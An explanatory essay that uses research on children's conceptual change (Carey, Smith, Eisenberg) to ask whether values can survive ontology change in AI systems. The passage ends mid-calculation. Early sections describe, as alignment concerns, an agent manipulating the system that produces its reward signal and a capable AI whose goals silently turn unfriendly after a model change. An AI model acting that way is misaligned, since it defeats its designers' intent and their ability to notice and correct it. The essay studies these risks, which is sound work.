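# Children's conceptual development as evidence that values survive ontology change

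## The problem of changing world models and the argument from childhood

Conceptual development is the process by which children acquire and rebuild their concepts, including life, mind, number, and right and wrong. A four-year-old and a twelve-year-old may both use the word "alive" but mean different things by it. On casual observation, though, many of the things children care about at four, such as their parents, animals and fair shares, still matter to them at twelve.

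Children's concepts appear to change while their concerns last. This bears on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An AI system that keeps learning may also come to represent the world in new terms, and its goals may not survive the change. If children's values do survive such a change, then at least one kind of learning mind can revise its concepts without losing its values.

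### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the problem for an artificial agent that chooses actions by predicting and rating their results. The agent predicts with a model of its environment, which de Blanc also calls its ontology. More generally, an ontology consists of the kinds of things, properties and relations that a mind uses to represent the world. The agent rates results with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. A programmer has to write that rule in some vocabulary, and the obvious choice is the vocabulary of the agent's model.

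Problems arise when an agent's world model changes. De Blanc points out that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so designers will want agents that can upgrade or replace their models. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its goal is ultimately about atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental or sharply defined, and the model may not include them at all. The agent may predict events in the region better than before but have no way to work out which of those events serve its goal.

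An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal uses terms that its new ontology no longer contains or no longer defines clearly. The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running interest in AI alignment, describes several ways a crisis could end for a very capable system. The system might keep pursuing its old goals, which in the worst case could threaten humanity's survival. It might stop understanding the world altogether and so pose no threat. Or its preferences might become unfriendly, perhaps without its makers noticing in time. The entry gives no estimate of how likely each outcome is.

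One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, because the possible input sequences stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, always tries to maximise the signal in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the outside world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever system produces the signal. He also remarks in passing that humans and other animals rely partly, though not entirely, on similar reward learning. This matters for the argument from childhood because a drive that responds to raw sensation could survive many changes in a child's concepts.

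De Blanc's proposed fix is to translate between the two models. A program searches for a map from each state of the new model to probabilities over the states of the old one, and for a second map in the opposite direction. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The agent can then rate any new state by translating it and averaging the old ratings, weighted by the probabilities.

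De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best result from ten runs of the search, the map matched each end with its counterpart and divided the new middle place about equally between the two inner places of the old corridor. The goal was preserved, with full value for the right-hand end and none for anywhere else.

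The choice of goal helped a good deal, because the right-hand end looks different from every other place in both models and is therefore easier to match between them. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would have given full value to the second place and about half to the third. It is hard to say whether that is faithful to the original goal.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and with sensors and controls that stay the same, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large models. De Blanc closes by observing that humans face ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out how people re-interpret their values when this happens.

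### A child who cares about living things

The LessWrong entry gives loss of faith in God as its human example. In that example, the motives that made sense to the believer under the old view become obsolete, and the person has to build a new set of preferences. Changes in the concept of life are far more common than loss of faith.

Suppose a four-year-old believes that one should be kind to living things. When interviewers ask preschoolers what it means to be alive, many say it means moving or being active, as Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev report in *Theories of Development* (2016). Preschoolers often count the sun and the wind as alive, along with animals and people, but deny that plants are. Carey and colleagues' explanation is that these children understand an animal as an agent that makes things happen and acts on intentions. Because the children link life with agency, they count the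 sun as alive, since it seems to do things, but not a tree, which mostly doesn't.

At around six or seven, on average, children begin to develop a different theory, in which food, air and water supply the energy that keeps a body working, and death is the breakdown of the body. They now group animals and plants together as living things and no longer count the sun as one.

The rule about kindness used to cover the dog, the wind and the sun, but not the oak. What it covers after the child's concept of life changes depends on how the rule is read. If it was a rule about things that act, it still covers the sun, even though the sun is not alive in the new sense. If it is a rule about living things in the new sense, it covers the oak and the lettuce too. If the point was to spare creatures that can suffer, it covers the dog but not the sun or the lettuce. The four-year-old never had to choose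 among these readings, and perhaps could not have, because the old concept did not distinguish things that the new one separates. Learning the new biology does not settle the choice either.

Learning a new fact rarely causes this sort of difficulty. A child who hears that whales breathe air revises a belief about whales, and any wish to protect whales stays as clear as it was before. Conceptual change, by contrast, restructures the concepts themselves, so that old ones split, merge or acquire a new core. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, gives the example of preschoolers who insist that cars are alive. Carey argues that their concept is probably different from the adult concept of life, and that their belief is true of their own concept rather than a mistake about cars. Carey says that children restructure their concepts of person and animal between roughly ages 4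 and 12, and adds that the average student does not finish until well into the second decade of life.

Carey and colleagues also defend a stronger thesis, which bears directly on de Blanc's repair. They argue that in conceptual change, no combination of the earlier concepts can express the later ones. If they are right, there is no exact translation between a child's two ontologies, and a value can carry over only through an approximate translation or by some route that does not involve the concepts.

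A conversation between Carey and her three-year-old daughter, Eliza, hints at the second possibility. Eliza thought it funny that statues are not alive and yet people can see them. Her grandfather was dead, she explained, "and that's sad, because we will never see him again." She had not separated being dead from being inanimate, so a visible statue seemed contradictory to her, and her mother could not clear up the confusion. But her sadness seems to be about the absence of a particular man, and it would make as much sense to an adult with a full theory of biology. One remark from one child cannot settle what the sadness depended on, but it is a reason to doubt that children's feelings always change with the concepts they use to explain them.

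A value, in the sense that matters for children, is a lasting disposition to care about something for its own sake, which shows in feeling, choice and judgement. This is much looser than a utility function. Nobody wrote a child's values over the states of a model, and a child can love a dog without any settled view of what kind of thing a dog is. It is therefore an open question whether children face de Blanc's problem at all, and for which of their values. When a concept changes, a value that seemed to go with it can meet any of five fates:

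- Persistence: the old value itself carries over to the new concept without anyone teaching or rewarding it afresh, as when a child works out that the oak is alive and, unprompted, minds seeing it cut down.
- Relearning: the value lapses or becomes undefined and other people teach it again in the new terms, as when a parent explains that plants are alive too and deserve some care.
- Regeneration: innate drives that the conceptual change leaves untouched produce the value again in the new terms, as might happen if an inborn response to small, helpless creatures made the child care about animals under any concept of animal.
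- Insulation: the value never depended on the concept that changed, for example because it was a response to a face or a cry.
- Replacement: a different value takes over under the old name, as when "kindness to living things" comes to mean doing what earns a teacher's praise.

It is often impossible to tell from the end result alone which of the five routes a child took. A twelve-year-old who is gentle with animals could have taken any of them, and finding out which requires evidence about what the child heard from others, when the concern appeared and what prompted it.

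### The argument and where it comes from

The argument from childhood is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because at least one case of it is actual. It has four premises:

1. Children's ontologies really change, in a way that goes beyond adding facts to the same concepts.
2. Children hold the same values after the change as before it.
3. Those values came through the change; neither other people nor innate drives supplied them again.
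4. Whatever carried the values through is present in the training of AI systems, or designers could put it there.

If all four hold, a trained AI system can rebuild its ontology and keep what it cares about.

Only persistence fully supports the argument from childhood. Replacement makes premise 2 false. Relearning and regeneration allow a child to have the same value at four and at twelve, but both contradict premise 3. Insulation is an awkward case because the child has the value throughout and nobody supplies it twice, but the terms of the value don't change, so it isn't an example of a value surviving such a change. An insulated value resembles the right-hand end of de Blanc's corridor, which the agent could recognise by sight whichever model it used.

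Evidence for one of the other fates could still be useful to designers, though it would support different designs. Widespread insulation would be a reason to anchor an AI system's goals to signals that stay the same as its model improves, and de Blanc's worry about proxies would then apply in full. Regeneration would be a reason to build in some equivalent of innate drives. Relearning is probably the least comforting result, since the system would need teachers when its concepts change and would still have to be willing to learn from them.

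An existence proof also provides less than an engineer would want. A single child who kept a single value through a change in ontology would be enough to show that values can survive such a change, but not how often they do or how much an ontology can change before a value is lost. In addition, children generally end up with concepts close to those of the adults around them, and an AI system might not.

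The argument's strategy comes from the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who proposed in 2022 that their field study how humans form values. Turner wrote the essay making the proposal and credited Pope with the tactic. They were responding to the standard puzzle of how to build a machine that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. The goal looks easy to define, but the definition relies on an atomic theory that the machine may later abandon. Earlier work had approached the puzzle through idealised agents such as AIXI. Turner and Pope answered that some people already care about diamonds, and others about dogs, so some true causal story must explain how a genome and an environment produced that concern, an assurance no one has for AIXI.

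Turner wanted to find the mechanism that makes values work out tolerably well in humans and learn to adjust it, so that a designer could produce a system that cares about diamonds or something else. Turner did not want to argue that values will probably work out in machines just because they do in humans. Turner believes that people handle shifts in ontology well. In an exchange about mechanisms, the researcher Stuart Armstrong agreed, but held that people partly adjust their values during these shifts rather than strictly maintaining them.

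Turner and Pope's examples are adults with an interest in diamonds or dogs, and the developmental argument extends theirs to children. An adult who learns that diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms has mostly just added a fact. Their concept of a diamond barely changes, so their continued fondness for diamonds is weak evidence about what happens when an ontology changes substantially. Much larger conceptual changes happen in nearly everyone during childhood, and psychologists have studied them since Jean Piaget's work in the 1920s. Using these changes as evidence makes premise 1 far easier to defend but premise 3 harder, because few children revise their concept of life without also learning from a parent, a teacher or a picture book what to be kind to.

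## How children's concepts are restructured

The first premise of the argument from childhood is that children's ontologies really change. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey, its best-known defender, thinks children sometimes rebuild their concepts much as scientists do when they change theories. Her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) describes where children's concepts start, how they change, and how a child could learn a concept that their existing ones can't express.

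### Carey's account

Carey argues that babies begin with not only sensations but also a few innate systems for representing objects, agents and rough quantities, which she calls core cognition. Each system has a built-in detector for one kind of thing, which the baby does not have to learn how to use. Newly hatched chicks are a simple example. Carey (2022) explains in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* that chicks have one mechanism that recognises the general shape of a bird and another that recognises bird-sized things that move by themselves. The chick treats whatever these mechanisms pick out as its mother and stays close to it.

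The systems of core cognition last for life in humans. When a task isolates them, adults show the same limits as infants. Part of a child's ontology therefore stays the same while the rest changes. If a child's concern for people or animals depends on the core representation of agents, that concern would survive because the representation stayed the same, rather than by persisting through a change in the concepts it depends on.

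People learn concepts such as germ, planet and weight as parts of explicit theories, and can give them up along with those theories. They have no innate detector for germs, for example.

Such concepts can change by differentiation, in which one concept splits in two. A group of experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence had a single concept, "degree of heat", where later physicists have two, heat and temperature. When someone pours two cups of water together, the amounts of heat add up but the temperatures do not. A cup at 80°F and a cup at 100°F make two cups at 90°F. A concept that covers both quantities is incoherent to anyone who has learned the difference. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, add the condition that the old concept must play no role in the new theory. A two-year-old who learns to tell collies from poodles has drawn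 a new distinction but does not meet this condition, because the concept of a dog is still useful.

Coalescence does the opposite, bringing things that seemed fundamentally different under one concept. Galileo, for example, gave up Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion. Children come to see objects, liquids and air as forms of matter, and animals and plants as living things. A concept can also acquire a new core when people change their minds about what is essential to it. Young children think of physical things roughly as those that they can perceive and that affect other things. Later, they think of them as things that have weight and take up space.

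Because the concepts in a theory help to define one another, several of them usually change together. Carey, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, calls the result local incommensurability. Some beliefs in the old system cannot be stated in the terms of the new one, and vice versa, but much of the rest overlaps, which can hide the difference. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a mother who asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and that dogs, cows and cats have babies too, but he decided that worms have "short worms" rather than babies. To him a baby was a small, helpless creature that needed a bigger one to look after it, and a small worm can do everything that a big worm can. If his mother had told him to be gentle with babies, he would presumably have agreed, and neither of them would have noticed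 that they had different rules in mind.

One objection is that children learn their words from adults, so it is hard to see how they could end up with an incommensurable language. Carey answers that children have to attach each new word to concepts they already have. But she concedes that she knows of no childhood equivalent of phlogiston, the substance that some eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Modern chemistry has no term that corresponds to it. This limits what we can learn from childhood, because in all of Carey's cases the old terms become unclear and none vanishes.

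### Weight and density

One of Carey's most detailed cases concerns weight and density. In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) tested 78 children aged 3 to 9 from a private day school and three nursery schools in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had claimed that young children do not distinguish size from weight. Smith and colleagues tested this with cubes, including large, light ones (styrofoam and balsa wood) and small, heavy ones (steel and brass). The children predicted whether each cube would fit into a box and whether it would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. They made only 11 mistakes in 624 predictions about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but erred less often on the cubes whose size was misleading (10%) than on the others (14%). Even three-year-olds seem to have separate concepts of size and weight.

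Density gave very different results. The experimenters used pairs of equal size to teach the children that steel pieces are heavier than aluminium ones. They then covered ten new blocks in yellow paper and asked the children to sort them into steel and aluminium families. The two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams and the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300 grams, so a child who sorted by weight alone would get some or all of these four wrong. To sort them correctly, the child had to notice that the small steel blocks were heavy for their size.

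In a harder version, the experimenter handed the child a small steel block and a large aluminium one together and asked which was steel. In a third task, children held pairs of uncovered cylinders and said whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

On the sorting task, 61% of the three-year-olds and 61% of the four-year-olds went purely by weight. Among children aged five to seven, the most common pattern was to judge some blocks by weight and others by heaviness for size. Half of the eight- and nine-year-olds sorted by density. Smith and colleagues then classified every child by their answers on all three tasks:

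| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The evidence for an undifferentiated concept comes from the children who gave mixed answers. They sometimes responded to heaviness for size, so they had the idea. But they used it interchangeably with plain heaviness to answer the same kind of question, and gave no sign of knowing that the two were different quantities. Smith and colleagues conclude that these children had a single concept of heaviness that included both. The English word "heavy" similarly covers both, since a heavy telephone is only heavy for a telephone. Smith and colleagues also conclude that three- and four-year-olds have no concept of density, but that fits only half of the children that age.

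Children's understanding of weight changed over the same years. In interviews with some of the children, 75% of those aged four to six said a piece of styrofoam weighed nothing. Among the eight- and nine-year-olds, 75% said it weighed a tiny bit, because "everything has to weigh something." The experimenters also repeatedly halved a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size. Half of the oldest children, but none of the four-year-olds, expected the clay to stay heavier however small the pieces became. The groups were small, with eight children of each age in the halving task, but the answers suggest that younger children think of weight as how heavy something feels, while older ones are starting to think of it as a property of all matter. Density makes much more sense to a child who thinks of weight this way, which is why Smith and colleagues see the split between weight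 and density as part of a change of theory.

The ages are open to question. Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite an experiment by Kohn in which preschoolers understood that an object's density affects whether it floats. This suggests that some sensitivity to density appears earlier than the tests with steel and aluminium blocks showed. It does not refute Smith and colleagues, because a child might use density to predict floating without having a concept of density separate from weight.

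### How a child could learn a new concept

People often learn by testing hypotheses against evidence, but a child with no distinct concept of density cannot form a hypothesis about density. Carey proposes that children acquire such concepts through Quinian bootstrapping, named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first memorises a set of symbols and the relations among them, and gives them their full meaning later. Until then the symbols are placeholders, as the counting words are for a toddler who can recite them but does not know what they mean.

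Carol Smith later designed a school curriculum on weight and density that shows how this can work. Carey describes the steps. At the start, the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" is almost meaningless to the pupils, because "density" means nothing to them and "weight" still means how heavy things feel. They study pictures of boxes evenly filled with dots, and work out that the number of dots per box is the number of dots divided by the number of boxes. They then use the pictures to represent real objects, with boxes standing for volume, dots for weight, and dots per box for density. The pictures show how two objects of the same size can have different weights.

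Other exercises challenge the old concept directly. Pupils who say a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why fifty grains weigh something, and they weigh a fingerprint on a sensitive balance. As they go back and forth between the pictures and the objects, the empty words gradually gain meaning.

Scientists invent their own placeholders, but children generally get theirs from adults, which adds to the doubts about the argument's third premise.

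The process is also slow. A third of Smith and colleagues' eight- and nine-year-olds still confused weight and density, and Carey reports that a large proportion of secondary-school students never fully separate them, even after being taught to. The education research organisation TERC followed pupils from grade 3 to grade 5. TERC's *Inferring material composition from weight and size* reports that pupils given special teaching became more likely over those two years to stack small cylinders until they matched a larger one before comparing weights.

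Individual steps can be much quicker. For her doctoral thesis, Carey tested about fifty children, aged five and six, who believed that pouring Coke into a thinner glass gave them more to drink. She let them check by drinking it. Most ignored the evidence, but about a fifth changed their minds on the spot. Carey recalls that only one thing predicted which children would learn: whether they already distinguished how much there was to drink from how it looked in the glass. The children who learned quickly therefore seem to have had some of the groundwork in place before the test.

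De Blanc's agent switches to a new model and immediately has to work out what its goal means there. A child, by contrast, has years to adjust, most of the child's other concepts stay the same, and parents can help with awkward cases as they arise. If children's values survive conceptual change, the slow pace may be part of the reason. The evidence from childhood is therefore more relevant to an AI system whose ontology changes gradually, one area at a time, than to one that replaces its whole world model at once.

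### Restructuring or something less

Elizabeth Spelke, an infant cognition researcher and Carey's colleague at Harvard, agrees that conceptual change is possible but thinks it extremely rare. According to Carey, Spelke holds that it happens only when scientists deliberately build theories. On this view, children mostly enrich the concepts they start with, so their ontology changes little or not at all. Their values might then last simply because their ontology does, and the first premise of the argument from childhood would be false. The dispute is hard to settle by observation. Carey and Spelke have written that telling conceptual change from incremental learning is as difficult in children as in the history of science.

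The best evidence against a pure enrichment view comes from people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that lowers IQ scores but leaves language relatively intact. Johnson and Carey tested ten adults with the syndrome, aged 21 to 53. The participants knew about as many facts about animals as typical children over twelve, but they answered like four-year-olds on questions that called for a biological theory of life. When asked why vampires bite people's necks, one participant who enjoyed vampire novels thought for a long time and said that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks."

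A later training study with children gave a similar result. Self-control and the ability to switch between rules predicted how much of the biological theory a child learned. Vocabulary predicted how many unconnected facts a child picked up, for example that crickets have ears on their legs. These results suggest that learning a theory takes more than learning facts. They do not establish the stronger claim that the new theory is impossible to express in the old terms.

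Andrea diSessa, who studies how students learn physics, doubts that beginners have a theory to restructure. In diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" account, intuitive physics is a large, loose collection of ideas, such as that more effort produces more effect. The situation determines which ideas a person uses, and learning reorganises the collection. Kloos and colleagues (2010) make a related objection to the weight and density case. They argue that a child's knowledge and the task together produce each answer, so no experiment can isolate a concept that doesn't distinguish density from heaviness.

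Some of Smith and colleagues' own data fit diSessa's view. Children who gave mixed answers were more likely to sort a difficult block correctly if they had recently handled a block of similar size and different material. Carey's main reply is that individual children answer consistently across many different tasks, which would be surprising if they were drawing on unconnected ideas. If diSessa is right, children have no single ontology to lose, and a value could last as long as the particular ideas it depends on.

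Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman agree with Carey that children have theories and revise them. In their Bayesian account, children consider different causal models of the world and shift their confidence among them as evidence comes in. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey objects that this explains how children choose between beliefs but not where the concepts in those beliefs come from. She accepts that a learner who posits hidden causes might gain new concepts in the process.

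Whether a child's values survive a change of ontology depends a lot on whether the alternative models share a vocabulary. If they do, the child could state a value in the shared terms and keep it whichever model they adopted, so there would be little risk of a crisis. The risk is higher if the child has to invent new terms.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that anyone can learn a truly new concept. He argued that learning a word involves testing a hypothesis about its meaning, and that a person must already have the concept to state the hypothesis. It follows that the concepts behind all simple words are innate, including "carburetor" and "quark". Carey calls this absurd, but admits that it is hard to say what is wrong with the argument. She answers that bootstrapping creates new terms instead of testing hypotheses in the old ones. If Fodor were right, children would only start using concepts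 they already had, and there would be no change of ontology for their values to survive.

The psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos raise a similar problem. They argue that if bootstrapping leads from the old concepts to the new ones, a function must connect the two, and so there must be a translation between them. Carey replies that translation means expressing a thought in a language one already has, whereas bootstrapping builds a new language. Her reply seems fair as a point about meaning, but it does not rule out an approximate translation like de Blanc's.

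The first premise seems to hold in a modest form. Children's concepts of weight and matter appear to change in structure between the ages of about five and nine, and learning more facts does not explain this change well. It is much less certain that the old and new concepts are strictly incommensurable.

### Old theories that remain

Experiments with adults indicate that people often keep their old concepts after acquiring new ones, although Carey's account may suggest that they lose them. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements from ten areas of science and mathematics as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Half of the statements, such as "Rocks are composed of matter", were either true under both childhood and scientific theories or false under both. The rest, such as "Air is composed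 of matter", were true under one and false under the other.

When the theories disagreed, students were less accurate and slower in all ten areas, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant in two of them. On the statements about matter, for example, they were right 61% of the time instead of 90%, and took about 3.7 seconds instead of 3.2. Shtulman and Valcarcel report that the delay was longer for theories that people tend to revise later in life, such as those about evolution, but in their figures for the individual areas, the average delay is shorter for those theories.

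In a further paper on the question, published in 2012, Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions, as quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, cite that work's finding that adults are slower and less accurate in judging that bubbles have weight than that bricks do, which recalls the children who thought styrofoam weighed nothing.

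The statements on which the theories disagree may just be harder. One of them is "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies", which would make most people stop and think. A Scientific American article on the 2012 paper cites two findings against this explanation. The students who knew the science best were especially slow on these statements, and in a separate experiment even biology professors hesitated over whether plants are alive. The second finding is more convincing because the professors almost certainly knew the answer. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) note that adults who have to decide quickly what is alive also have more trouble with comets and rivers than with brooms and towels.

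If old theories remain, learning a new ontology may not remove the terms that a child's values depended on. A twelve-year-old might give a biologist's answer about which things are alive but still care about animals because of an earlier idea of them as creatures that act and want things. The concern would be the same as before, but it would not have carried over into the new ontology. The child would be like an agent that adopts a new model but still consults its old one to decide what matters.

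## How to tell whether a value persisted or was learned again

A girl may be kind to animals at both four and twelve under any of the five fates of her original concern. To tell which one occurred, a researcher has to know what happened between those ages, and what would have happened without her parents' teaching or her innate drives.

### What each fate predicts

The five possible fates of a value have different observable consequences. The predictions below follow from the definitions of the fates, not from experiments.

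| Fate | Dip in concern during the transition? | Extends to new cases without teaching? | Depends on continued teaching? | Depends on intact innate drives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | No, or only brief hesitation | Yes, as soon as the child applies the new concept to them | No | No, once the value has formed |
| Relearning | Yes, until someone teaches the value again | No, or only to cases close to those taught | Yes | Only on those that make the child willing to learn from others |
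| Regeneration | Probably, until the drives have had time to work | Only after the new cases have triggered the drives | No | Yes |
| Insulation | No | Only to cases with the old cue, such as a face or a cry | No | Only if the response to the cue is innate |
| Replacement | Perhaps not in what the child says, but the child's choices change | Wherever the new motive applies | Depends on the new motive | Depends on the new motive |

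The most obvious sign of relearning is a dip in the value, but it is not very reliable. Conceptual change is slow, so relearning could consist of many small losses that parents quickly repair, with no visible dip.

A child's concern for others can also decline without the child losing a value. *The development of sympathy from 5 to 7 years* contrasts predictions by two psychologists. Martin Hoffman expects concern to increase with age, while Dale Hay expects children's helpfulness to decline after infancy because they learn rules about who deserves help. In one experiment the paper cites, children aged four to eight were more willing to help a child who had suffered greater damage, was not to blame for it, or had helped them before. These considerations mattered more to the older children. A child who learns such rules will help fewer people, but may care just as much about those who seem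 to deserve help.

A better test is whether the child extends the value to new cases, provided the researcher knows what the value was about. Carey's four-year-old, who thought that worms had "short worms" rather than babies, would eventually learn that these are babies too. If he then became gentler with small worms, and no adult had said anything about them, that would suggest that his concern for babies had persisted. If he didn't, he would not necessarily have lost that concern. He may have cared about helpless creatures all along and not see a small worm as helpless.

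The predictions about teaching and innate drives are harder to test. Researchers cannot ask parents to stop teaching their children to be kind, but they can compare families that teach different things, or look for cases that adults rarely mention. To test the predictions about innate drives, they can study people with unusual emotional responses, or use twins to estimate how much of the variation in concern is inherited.

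### What different studies can show

A cross-sectional study compares children of different ages at one time, as Smith and colleagues did in their experiments on weight and density. The method is quick, but it is a poor test of whether values last. If four-year-olds and eight-year-olds both give away six of their ten stickers on average, generosity might have persisted, or the older children might have lost it and learned it again. The two groups may also have had different upbringings.

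A longitudinal study follows the same children, but even then "stable" can mean two different things. Chu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Change of Bullying Behavior in Children and Adolescents*, distinguish rank-order stability, which is how well individuals keep their positions relative to one another, from mean-level change, which is how far the group's average moves. The following made-up numbers for five children show how far apart these can be:

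| Child | Stickers given at age 4 | At age 8, if concern halves | At age 8, if the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ella | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with age 4 | – | +1 | −1 |

In the first scenario, every child gives half as much as before but keeps the same rank. The correlation between the two ages is perfect, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would miss the loss. In the second, the average is the same at both ages, but the most generous child has become the least generous, and only Chloe gives what she gave at four. The argument from childhood depends on evidence that individual children keep their own level of concern, so a study has to report both the average and the correlation.

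Longitudinal studies often leave a year or more between visits, so they could easily miss a dip that lasted three months. A microgenetic study, in which researchers see the same children many times over days or weeks while a concept is changing, is more likely to catch one. Researchers could check whether concern for a new case appears in the same session as the new concept or only later, perhaps after a conversation at home. But repeated questions may themselves teach the child something, and few researchers can keep up weekly sessions for as long as a major conceptual change takes.

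Neither design shows what caused a change. To find out, researchers need a training study, in which they bring about the conceptual change themselves. They might take preschoolers who don't yet think of plants as alive and randomly assign half of them to lessons on how living bodies work, with no hint about how to treat living things. The other half would get equally long lessons on something else. Afterwards, all the children would have chances to protect or neglect animals and plants.

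If the first group became more careful with plants, the change in their concepts would probably be the cause, since nobody had taught them to care. If they became less concerned about animals than the other children, their old concern probably depended on the old concept. Some doubt would remain, because short lessons may add facts without changing a theory, and a teacher who is excited about living things may convey that they matter. Learning that a plant needs water might also trigger an innate response to creatures in need, which would be regeneration rather than persistence.

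### When the same score means something different

Comparisons between ages assume that a test measures the same thing at each age. Moriarity, Mac Giollabhui and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the ASEBA Youth/Adult Self-Reports*, call this longitudinal measurement invariance. Without it, a difference between two scores may come partly from the test. *Longitudinal change in restricted and repetitive behaviors from 8-36 months* gives an example involving sex rather than age. Social norms may make girls more likely than boys to agree that they cry easily, in which case a questionnaire with this item will overstate how depressed girls are.

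Researchers can test for invariance statistically. In *The Positivity Scale*, they tested a questionnaire on positive outlook, which includes the item "I have great faith in the future", with pupils in primary and secondary school. Their model treats each answer as the result of an underlying trait. They first let the age groups differ in how strongly each answer depends on the trait and in which answer a pupil with a given level of the trait tends to choose. They then required the strengths to be equal, to test whether the questionnaire ranks pupils in the same way at both ages. Finally, they required the typical answers to be equal as well, which is necessary for comparing averages. The questionnaire passed, so they could interpret the difference in average outlook between the two groups as real.

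Such tests detect items that behave differently from the rest, but they may miss a change in meaning if every item changes in the same way. A questionnaire about kindness to "living things" could have this problem, because many four-year-olds count the sun as a living thing and many ten-year-olds count an oak. The stronger Carey's evidence that children's concepts change, the less researchers can rely on questions that use those concepts.

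The opposite problem arises when the same disposition leads to different behaviour at different ages, which psychologists call heterotypic continuity. Petersen, Demko and colleagues (2025) describe its effect on research into behaviour problems in *Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity*. Antagonistic children often hit or bite when they are small and later break rules or use drugs. An item such as "bites others" is therefore of little use for assessing teenagers. "Disobedient to authority figures" may be a sign of trouble in a small child, but in an older person it may reflect a protest against injustice.

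Care for other people probably changes in similar ways. A toddler may pat a crying friend, whereas a twelve-year-old may tactfully leave the friend alone for a while. A researcher who measured care by counting pats would wrongly conclude that the older child cared less.

Petersen and colleagues address this by asking about different behaviours at different ages and linking the scores through the items that suit both ages. In a test with 231 children between the ages of 3 and 7½, scores from age-appropriate items correlated somewhat better with observers' ratings of compliance and attention than scores from identical items did, by 0.07 to 0.13. Statistical linking brought a further modest improvement. The method seems sensible, but researchers must still decide which behaviours at twelve express the same disposition as patting at two, and if they choose badly, a new disposition will look like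 the old one persisting.

### Children who shared at preschool

One of the longest studies of whether concern for others lasts is *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999). It began with 37 children aged four and five and followed 32 of them to the age of 23 or 24, with a session about every two years. Psychologists use "prosocial" for voluntary behaviour meant to benefit someone else.

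Observers watched each child at preschool for at least 70 two-minute periods and recorded sharing and helping, noting whether another child had asked for it. Eisenberg and colleagues expected only spontaneous sharing to predict later concern for others. Sharing means giving something up, while helping often requires very little sacrifice, and children who share on request may just be unassertive.

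The later tests changed as the children grew older. At 9–10 and again at 11–12, the children earned eight nickels and could secretly give some of them to needy children. As teenagers, they could help the experimenter by filling in extra questionnaires at home and posting them back. They also rated their own helpfulness and sympathy, and their mothers and friends rated them too.

Spontaneous sharing predicted many of the later measures. Children who had shared more at preschool tended to donate more nickels, and they rated themselves as more sympathetic at every session from ages 13–14 to 21–22, though not at 23–24. Their friends also rated them as more sympathetic at all three sessions between ages 19 and 24. Spontaneous helping and sharing on request predicted no more of the later measures than expected by chance.

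With 32 people, a correlation needs to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant and about 0.30 to be marginally significant. Eisenberg and colleagues include marginal results among their findings, so some of the links may have been only about 0.30. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. The children who had shared more described themselves as less impulsive at 19–20, with a correlation of −0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to −0.66. Since the study tested many correlations, some of the significant ones are probably flukes or overestimates.

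However, measurement error could also have made the links look weaker than they were. The average child shared spontaneously 0.023 times per two-minute period, or about twice over all the observations, so one more or one fewer act of sharing would have changed a child's score a lot. The observers agreed 75% to 86% of the time, but even perfect agreement would not have corrected the low score of a generous child who happened to have little to share that month.

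Psychologists have a standard correction for this. The reliability of a measure is the proportion of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. To estimate the correlation between the underlying traits, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.35 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is

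0.35 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.35 ÷ 0.648 ≈ 0.54.

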